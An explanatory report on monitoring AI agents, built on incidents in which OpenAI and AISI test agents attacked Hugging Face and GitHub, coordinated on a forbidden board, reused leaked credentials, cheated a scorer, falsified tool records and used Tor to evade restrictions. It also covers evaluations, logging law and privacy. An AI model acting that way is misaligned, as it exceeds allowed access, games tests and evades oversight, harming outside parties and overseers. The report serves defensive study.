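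The evidence had other gaps. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times and tested their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Resets of the agents' environments had erased parts of many transcripts. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20, a day after agents gained control of the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of agents successfully editing or deleting posts, but can't rule it out.

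They couldn't explain why many agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at the same moment early on July 12. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply as a result, more than a day before the company cut off access. Someone looking only at a chart of attacks per hour might credit the defenders with that fall.

As at Hugging Face, language models did most of the reading, and safety filters interfered until OpenAI removed them. Wijk and colleagues are much more open than Hugging Face about the drawbacks. One of their analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to add malicious code to a private repository without making clear that the code was malicious. The analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they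 might not have noticed if it had lied. Hugging Face gives no error rate for its own analysis, so its division of the 17,000 events into real damage and decoys deserves some caution.

The outside team also couldn't run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. This conflicts with containment, which means shutting such a model down. A locked copy that investigators can use under supervision would serve both purposes.

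### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had open internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer rejected it.

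On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Before publishing its account, AISI notified GitHub, where much of the activity had taken place, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind.

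Containment was fast, but detection had been slow. The activity had begun on July 25, and the alert came from general network monitoring. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation while it ran. The alert might never have come if the agent had not used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

AISI also found that one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents followed them. Similarly, at OpenAI on July 19, agents from a different model used keys that earlier agents had left in the package store. After stopping a run, staff therefore also have to find and remove the accounts, files and keys it left behind, including those on other companies' services.

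AISI plans to add live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends human approval for code changes and messages to outsiders. In this case the first human check came from the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part in the test.

### The Australian government portal

An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal on June 18, and the agency learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. The dates alone don't show when OpenAI discovered the entry. It might have done so in September and told the agency at once, or known for weeks and said nothing. Either way, the agency had no reason to check its records or replace its credentials during that time.

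### How long each stage took

The table measures each case from the earliest relevant action with a known date.

| Case | From action to alert | From alert to containment | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, break-in to the package store in June | One day | 8 days, until staff took the store offline | JFrog, on July 6 |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11½ days from renewed internet access, and the alert was about something else | 5 hours 34 minutes to the first stopped runs; 10 days to the last model version | Hugging Face, one day after the alert |
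| Hugging Face, as the victim | At most about 2½ days for alert and containment together | Included in the previous figure | Public, three days after it cut off access |
| AISI | About three days | Within one hour | GitHub, before AISI published its account |
| Australian portal | Unclear | Unclear | The agency, 84 days after the entry |

The figures depend on what counts as containment, so OpenAI could fairly report anything from five and a half hours to ten days. An operator that tracks its response times should record when it stopped the first run, when it revoked the last credential, and when it had removed everything the agents left behind.

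An average "time to resolve" would also be misleading, because it would hide whether the delay came before or after the alert. In June, OpenAI's alert arrived within a day, but the agents kept their access for another eight days. At AISI, almost all of the delay came before the alert, so the two organisations needed different fixes.

### Detection failures and escalation failures

A detection failure means nobody receives a warning, whereas in an escalation failure somebody receives one but nobody acts on it, either because it never reaches a person with the authority to act or because that person misjudges it.

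OpenAI detected the problem twice, first when a team noticed the messages in May and again when responders found the message board on June 27. More sensors would have added little at either point. OpenAI lacked a way to put the two observations together in front of somebody who could stop the work. A dashboard could have shown the May observation as an open case attached to the package store, so that the June responders would have found it when they looked up the store.

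OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the attack. From July 8 to July 13, hundreds of agents used a forbidden message board and reached the internet, but OpenAI's timeline includes no monitoring alert. In June, the agents' administrator rights also went unnoticed for nine days, until the store crashed.

Stopping the run on June 27 probably would not have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on July 7 or later. Stopping one run would have ended that run's access without changing the model. The stop would probably have prevented the attack only if it had led OpenAI to ask why its agents were passing notes, and to keep the evaluations closed until it had an answer. OpenAI did stop the work on July 5, but restarted it two days later without that answer.

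AISI's case was mainly a detection failure, since its staff acted quickly once they had an alert. The institute also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. No detector would have flagged the outdated judgement, which is a posture finding that somebody has to review on a schedule.

### What OpenAI plans to change

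OpenAI plans changes to both detection and escalation. For detection, it is setting a common minimum level of monitoring across its research systems and adding sensors to individual machines. It is also planting tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate job should touch, and running automatic probes to check that the alarms work.

The largest change is wider monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI had mostly used this on agents that write code for its staff, and now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The independent findings support this approach. Agents that went to great lengths to falsify their tool records still discussed the cheating openly in their reasoning. That could change if future models learn that their reasoning is monitored.

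OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a concern. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and tools to halt all runs of a given task or agent type at once.

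This reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. It also means more interruptions. A detector that was mostly wrong, like the one in the earlier example of a million tool calls, would force staff to pause harmless work whenever they couldn't dismiss a false alarm within half an hour. The rule can work only if the most severe category stays small and its alerts are usually right. OpenAI's report doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the new monitor.

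OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it, and later tested its production safeguards on the same incident, already knowing what to look for. A page also only gets someone to look at the screen, which people were already doing on June 27.

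OpenAI plans a new protocol intended to deal with that problem. It will list behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the notes in May. It will also name who may pause work, isolate systems, tell outsiders and approve a restart. Restarts need particular care because the agents were back on the internet on July 8, within a day or so of the evaluations resuming. OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings when it published these plans.

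## How does monitoring relate to evaluation?

The incidents at OpenAI and AISI took place during evaluations, which test what a model or agent does on a chosen set of tasks. An evaluation before release normally uses tasks with known answers, so the tester can grade every run. Monitoring covers real tasks, but usually nobody has labelled the results right or wrong.

### What a test can establish

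The company could test its invoice agent before it goes live on 200 made-up invoices, 20 of which contain hidden instructions to pay a stranger. The company knows the correct account for each invoice, so it can count the agent's mistakes. It can also test the agent against attacks that might not occur for years.

A perfect score on the 20 attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks. An agent that falls for one attack in seven would pass all 20 about 5% of the time, and real attackers will try things the testers didn't think of.

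Monitoring shows how often people notice things going wrong in real work, but it reveals little about attacks that nobody has tried. A year without a fraudulent payment could mean that the agent resists hidden instructions, or that nobody sent it any.

An agent can also behave badly and still produce a correct outcome. If the invoice agent pays the right account but copies the supplier list to an outside server, it will pass any test that checks only the payment. *AgentSpy* therefore examines what agents did in runs that passed all their test cases.

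Real work is also messier than most tests. *AlphaEval* (2026) turned the requirements of seven companies into 94 tasks and kept the vague instructions and mixed file types. The best agent set-up averaged only 64.41 points.

### How well do tests predict behaviour in use?

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's forecasts of how new models would behave with what the models did after release. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the release, the same grading model counted them in real conversations with the new model.

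This simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. One of OpenAI's usual tests, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right, about what chance would give.

The predicted rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but one forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums in its web browser while presenting them as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one.

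A simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better than this forecast overall, though it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. An operator can therefore treat last month's monitoring as a decent forecast of next month until something important changes.

Tests can mislead because models can recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort runs into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during one. But in one set of tests for scheming, the model's reasoning included a reference to being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were among the obvious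 clues. A supplier name like "Test Supplier 1" could be another, so the invoice company should use realistic names in its tests.

These results come mostly from chat and may not carry over to agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, which outside researchers can use. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, but errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents were about 37 times as large as for the others.

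### The loop between tests and traces

The invoice company can use tests to set up its monitoring, and then use what it finds to improve the tests.

Tests come first, because there are no real runs to learn from yet. Suppose the company's detector gives each payment a suspicion score. On the 200 test invoices, the company finds a threshold that catches all 20 attacks and flags 4 of the 180 honest invoices. At that rate, 630 invoices a month would produce about 14 false alerts. The agent never needed to edit a supplier's record during the tests, so the company doesn't give it that permission.

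Once the agent is live, a clerk grades every alert and the traces of 30 runs picked at random. The first month might produce 40 false alerts instead of 14, because real suppliers send more unusual invoices than the testers invented, and the company would then adjust the threshold. The random runs are needed because the detector raises no alert for the problems it misses. They give a rough estimate of how often common errors occur, such as wrong amounts, but would probably miss a single fraud.

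After discovering the fraud, the company turns it into a test case. It saves the email with the hidden lines and the supplier's record as it stood that day, and records "ask a clerk" as the correct result. It should add variations, such as a forged invoice. It also needs genuine invoices that the agent should pay without asking, because otherwise an agent that refers everything to a clerk would get full marks.

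The company then retests the agent on the whole collection whenever there is a new model, tool or prompt, running each case several times because the agent's behaviour varies. It should compare what the agent did as well as whether the agent passed. AgentSpy measures how similar runs are in the files, commands and outside hosts they involve. For 73 of 77 tasks, one model's repeated runs of the same task were more alike than sets of runs that included a different task. A similar comparison might show that an updated invoice agent has started to contact a new server, though it is harder to spot a small change within one task than to tell different tasks apart.

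The company should retest the agent on a schedule, perhaps once a month, as well as after known changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed agent and found that its performance also changed when no release was recorded. Williams and colleagues similarly found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

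### How a grade attaches to a trace

Evaluation grades are most useful when shown beside the actions they assess. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines the `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event for recording them. Where possible, the software links this event to the span (the record of an operation) being evaluated, so an analyst who opens the span can find the grade. If the span's identifier isn't available, the event can carry the identifier of the model's response instead.

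A grade for the fraudulent payment might contain these fields, with invented values:

- `gen_ai.evaluation.name = payee_matches_record`
- `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value = 0.0`
- `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label = fail`
- `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation = "Paid 9035; the supplier's record shows 4471"`

Only the name is always required. The label exists because a score of 1 could be good on one scale and bad on another.

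The event has no field for who gave the grade, which matters because people grade differently. In a survey of 306 practitioners cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a changing mix of reviewers hid a real improvement until the researchers adjusted for it. If a strict clerk takes over from a lenient one, the invoice agent's grades will fall even though the agent hasn't changed. The company should add its own field for the reviewer and have both clerks grade some of the same runs.

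The same study found that severe failures did not track improvements in the agent's structured behaviour. A dashboard should chart severe failures separately, since a rising average could hide them. Complaints from suppliers are a useful outside check on both.

### What NIST found about monitoring

A reviewer can grade a payment only if they know what the right payment was. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of such reliable correct answers, or "ground truth", among many obstacles to monitoring. The document, also known as NIST AI 800-4, appeared in March and draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

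They sort monitoring into six categories. The examples for the invoice agent are added here.

| Category | What it checks | For the invoice agent | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of invoices paid correctly | Missing ground truth; gradual changes in data or performance |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Delays and failed tool calls | Logs scattered across many systems |
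| Human factors | Whether people can understand it and its output is good | Whether the clerk understands approval requests | People ignore surveys, or answer only when unhappy |
| Security | Whether it withstands attacks and misuse | Hidden instructions in emails | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Whether payments follow accounting rules | Complex and changing policies |
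| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes human flourishing | Effects on clerks' jobs across many firms | Harm spread too thinly for incident logs to capture |

Most security dashboards focus on the fourth row, but an attack can first appear in another. The invoice fraud was a payment error before anyone knew it was an attack, and the company learned the correct answer only when the supplier complained three weeks later. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct answers, or labels, are often late, expensive or unavailable.

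The scattered logs make grading harder too, because a clerk may need several of them to grade one run.

Workshop participants also wanted guidance on baselines, on how large a deviation should trigger a review, and on what to do after an anomaly. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get. An example would be a dashboard that charts token use in detail but doesn't record whether payments were correct.

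Rao and colleagues collected views and didn't test monitoring methods, so their document can't show which obstacle causes the most harm. Its categories are still a useful checklist for finding what a dashboard leaves out.

### Replaying recorded activity

A recorded incident is useful for testing a detector because it combines real activity with a known outcome. In a replay, the operator runs the detector over old records as if they were arriving live. The company could write its rule about payments to unfamiliar accounts, then run it over three months of traces, or about 1,890 payments. It should replay the records in their original order so that the rule can't use anything that arrived later. The company would then see whether the rule flags the fraud before the money leaves, and how many honest payments it flags.

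If a detector misses an attack when replayed on past records, that is strong evidence against it, because it would probably have missed the attack live. Catching the attack is weaker evidence in the detector's favour, because the agent in the records can't react to being stopped and the person who wrote the rule already knew about the attack.

Operators can also replay the agent itself by giving a new version the old tasks. This is harder, since the new version may make tool calls that the old one didn't, and letting it use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used coding agents. At first, a second model mistook the simulated runs for real ones only 11.6% of the time. When the model imitating the tools had access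 to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

### What OpenAI tested after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI claims that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Its report describes three tests in support of this claim.

| Safeguard | Test | Result |
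|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous hacking tasks | Evaluation on the agents' replies in ExploitGym | Would have flagged high-risk replies; no rate given |
| The system prompt and agent software used in products | New runs measuring how often a model attacks systems outside its task | Fell to less than 1% of the rate with a simpler research set-up |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions | Replay of some runs from the incident | Flagged most dangerous actions in each run; number of runs not given |

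The filters are the least convincing of the three because ExploitGym is a hacking exercise, and a filter could flag nearly all of it without distinguishing the assigned hacking from the attack on Hugging Face.

The drop of more than a hundredfold is the most impressive result, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and the Codex set-up in another. Even if the rate carried over exactly, 1% of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack is still about 7 agents. A few agents might have been enough, since one found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for all the others.

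Auto-review comes closest to a fair test because it checks individual actions. But OpenAI doesn't give its false-alarm rate on ordinary runs, and the agents' runs were recorded, so they couldn't respond to it. OpenAI found that the models rarely gave up on a task, so live agents would probably have tried something else after a refusal. They might also have tried to fool the reviewer, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to fool the test's scorer.

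All three tests took place after OpenAI knew what the attack looked like. Detecting an attack as it happens is stronger evidence, because the system has to pick it out from ordinary work without a hint, and somebody has to act on the alert. OpenAI had an alert on June 27, but the run continued.

OpenAI could make its replays more convincing by testing detectors the way it tested its release forecasts. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before they looked at the real rates. OpenAI could similarly fix a detector's settings, test it on a mix of ordinary runs and incidents that the detector's developers hadn't seen, and publish both the missed incidents and the false alarms.

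### Why evaluations need live monitoring

An evaluation can cause real harm if the agent has real tools. Besides the cases at OpenAI and AISI, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. There are too many of these reports to treat the Hugging Face attack as an isolated event, though they don't give a rate per test.

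Evaluations can be riskier than ordinary use because testers remove safeguards, give agents a long time to work and sometimes set tasks that nobody can solve. In OpenAI's tests, the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board. Monitoring could therefore focus on runs that have gone on for hours without progress.

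In a less dramatic case on May 8, a training run included a spreadsheet task that linked to online files. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package store to reach the files. The attempt failed, but an alert could have shown staff both that the task was broken and that the agent had done something it shouldn't have.

Live monitoring also protects test results. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. If nobody notices such a cheat, the score measures cheating instead of hacking skill, and the company may base its first permissions and alert thresholds on that score.

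The main objection to monitoring an evaluation is that it could distort the results. Filters that block hacking would hide how much a model can do, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects monitoring. But a monitor can record actions and alert staff while blocking only connections that leave the exercise. Some effect on behaviour may remain, which is acceptable when evaluators would otherwise learn of an attack from its victim.

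The invoice company has a smaller version of the same problem. It should test its agent with a dummy payment tool and monitor the real payment system during the test, in case somebody has connected the agent to it by mistake.

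## What must be logged, for how long, and who may read it?

A company may want to keep every trace indefinitely so that it can replay old runs or investigate late complaints. However, traces contain a lot of information about customers and staff, and data protection law limits how long the company may keep it. European law also sets a minimum retention period for some agents. For the rest, including the invoice agent, the company mostly has to decide for itself how long to keep traces.

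### Which agents are high-risk?

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III of the Act lists one group of high-risk uses, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The other group covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, mainly where the AI has a safety function and the product needs an outside assessment.

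The invoice agent probably belongs to neither group, since it pays suppliers and doesn't assess anyone's credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also clarifies that software intended only for automation or efficiency has no safety function. The Omnibus names agentic AI only in a list of codes for the technologies that an assessment body is qualified to examine.

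An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. One that only summarises their CVs is harder to classify, because the Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk of harm. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission issued new draft guidelines on classification around the time of the Omnibus.

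### The duties and their dates

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and market it or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, which use a system in their work. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties on high-risk systems. In the table, "postponed" means postponed until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

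| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | Postponed |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Postponed |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Postponed |
| 26 | Deployer | Oversee and monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Postponed |
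| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system's performance after sale | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Provider, sometimes deployer | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

The last two rows leave it unclear whether any provider has to report incidents before December 2027. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. The Omnibus didn't postpone that part of the Act, but it did postpone the section that determines which systems are high-risk. A provider in one of the listed areas would be wise to have a reporting procedure ready now.

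Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for agents, because their providers often change the model or tools. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### What the logs must contain

The logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

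Article 12 lists required fields only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether a log must include prompts, tool results or the text an agent read. A provider might argue that OpenTelemetry's default spans are enough because they record events automatically. That seems doubtful for an agent that reads outsiders' emails, since those spans leave out the content.

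Under the rule reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. Both rules cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other law, especially data protection law, can override them. If a vendor hosts the agent and holds its traces, the contract should give the deployer a right to retrieve them.

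Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof. Better evidence would be a record naming the reviewer, the event that triggers a review, and the person who decides what happens next. Such a record could have helped OpenAI on June 27, when its staff found the agents' message board and let the run continue.

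Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* explains that, after sale, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply some of these data. The Commission is due to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties apply.

### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident under the Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

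- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if somebody has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The first report may be incomplete. This helps when the report concerns an agent, because finding the cause of an agent's action can take longer than two days.

The deployer must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. According to the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's consultation on incident reporting, this includes cases where the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours.

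The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For example, it would have to tell them before rewriting an agent's system prompt to see whether the fault disappears. An exact copy of the agent and its settings would let investigators run that test without changing the original.

### What six security agencies advise

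The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies is advisory and carries a disclaimer that readers should not treat it as legal advice. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of the five, announced it on 1 May. The other four are the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies' advice on logging goes well beyond the wording of Article 12. They recommend that operators monitor user prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They also recommend recording every change to an agent's identity or privileges, and requiring human approval to delete a log. They recommend storing all this efficiently but don't suggest a retention period.

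For privileges, they recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and listing it in a registry, which staff should regularly compare with the agents that are actually running. Systems should refuse any agent that isn't on the list. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and software should check authority again at each request. One of their scenarios shows why. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because every entry carries the trusted agent's name, so keeping it longer wouldn't have made the fraud easier to spot.

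The agencies recommend that written policies name who owns the risk and who is accountable for errors. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The agencies also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent that sends thousands of euros to suppliers hardly fits that description. A company that followed the advice strictly would have the agent prepare each payment and a clerk send it. The guidance includes no tests of its recommendations, so a company can't tell from it how much each one would improve safety.

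### Why full traces are a privacy problem

The invoice agent's traces contain suppliers' bank details, the names and phone numbers of their staff, and whatever else people put in emails, such as an illness that delayed an invoice. If a tool call includes a password or access token, the trace may contain that too. Storing full traces creates a second copy of all this. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and keys in one place.

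European data protection law still applies to these records, and the Omnibus expressly leaves it in force. Under the GDPR, the main such law, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and keep them only as long as that purpose requires. The company must therefore be able to justify to the data protection authority each field it logs and each extra month it keeps the data. Possible future usefulness is a weak justification for keeping every email for years.

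Employees' prompts are the hardest case. An employer has good reason to keep them, because they may be the only evidence of what a person asked an agent to do, as with the insider in the patching scenario. But a clerk's prompts also show how often the clerk asks for help, which mistakes they make and when they take breaks. If managers can browse these records, staff may take their questions to private AI accounts that the company can't monitor.

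Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The monitoring software could itself be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A language model that checks the invoice agent's traces for fraud has a different purpose, but if the company used it to score its clerks, the model would probably need to meet the high-risk rules.

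### What privacy measures cost an investigator

The company can choose to keep only metadata, as OpenTelemetry does by default. This protects people well but leaves the investigator without the email or the account numbers. If the company also keeps a fingerprint of each email, a short code computed from the text, the investigator can confirm that a copy in the mailbox is the one the agent read. The fingerprint doesn't help if somebody has deleted that copy.

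Redaction removes sensitive details and keeps the rest of the text. If the software replaces every account number with the word "account", it also removes the evidence of fraud, because a reader can no longer tell account 4471 from account 9035. Replacing each number with its own consistent code keeps the accounts distinct. The codes should depend on a secret key, because otherwise anyone could compute the codes for all likely account numbers and look for matches.

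Passwords and tokens are the easiest data to redact because investigators rarely need to read them, but they may need to know whether two records contain the same one. OpenAI connected its break-in to the attack on Hugging Face partly by finding Hugging Face's credentials in preserved files. Replacing each credential with a keyed code would still allow that kind of match.

Encryption keeps the full record but makes it unreadable without a key. It protects against someone who steals the stored logs, but not against a curious employee who has the key. Detectors must read the content before it is encrypted or have access to the key. Encryption also makes searching many runs slower, and if the key is lost, the evidence can't be recovered.

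Keeping logs for only a short time limits how much a thief or a manager can read, but the evidence may be gone by the time people discover a problem. The supplier complained after three weeks, so a 14-day limit would have destroyed the trace. The Australian agency learned of the intrusion into its portal after 84 days. A six-month limit would have preserved the records in both cases.

Restricting who can read traces preserves the most evidence. The main drawback is delay, which matters if the only person who can approve access is unavailable. The company should arrange cover for nights and weekends, and record who opened which trace and why. It should also restrict which software can read traces, because a detector that sends them to an outside model provider gives that provider a copy.

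### A retention plan for the invoice agent

The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so the six-month minimum doesn't apply. Under the plan below, the company keeps a small record of every payment for 18 months and the full text for 90 days. These periods are a judgement for this company, and its lawyers should check them against national rules.

| What the company keeps | How long | Who may open it |
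|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier, times, agent identity, tool names and errors | 18 months | Security analysts |
| Amount, account paid, account on file, source of each number, rule version, decision and approving clerk | 18 months | Security analysts, head of accounts and auditors |
| Fingerprints of emails, and keyed codes for credentials | 18 months | Security analysts |
| Emails, prompts, model replies and full tool results, encrypted and without credentials | 90 days | An analyst, for a named case, after a second person approves |
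| Everything connected with an open incident | Until the case closes | Investigators on the case |

An 18-month retention period covers a financial year and the audit that follows it, when someone may notice a payment that no supplier complained about. Keeping the email text for 90 days leaves time for a supplier to chase an overdue invoice and gives the company about 1,890 payments on which to replay a new detection rule. A thief who broke into the encrypted store and also got the key could read the emails behind those payments. Keeping the text for 18 months would expose the emails behind about 11,340.

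The plan works well for this fraud, because after three weeks the investigator can still open the full trace and read the hidden lines. If the supplier had waited five months, the investigator would still see that the agent paid 9035, that 4471 was on file and that 9035 came from an email. But without the email, they couldn't tell whether the agent had followed hidden instructions or a forged invoice, or rerun the agent on the same text to test what caused the payment. The mailbox might still have the email, and its fingerprint would confirm that it was the one the agent read.

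When the company turns the fraud into a permanent test case, it should replace the real names and account numbers with realistic invented ones. Otherwise the test collection will hold personal data with no deletion date.

The plan would need to change for a high-risk agent, such as one that ranks job applicants. The company would have to decide whether the emails and model replies are part of the logs it must keep for six months. Until the Commission or a court settles that question, keeping them for six months under the same access rules is the safer way to comply with the AI Act, provided the company can justify the extra three months under data protection law.

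The IAPP notes that many mid-sized companies have retention policies but can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The company can check both by asking an analyst each quarter to retrieve the full trace of a payment from 80 days ago and confirm that the text in the trace of a payment from 100 days ago is gone.
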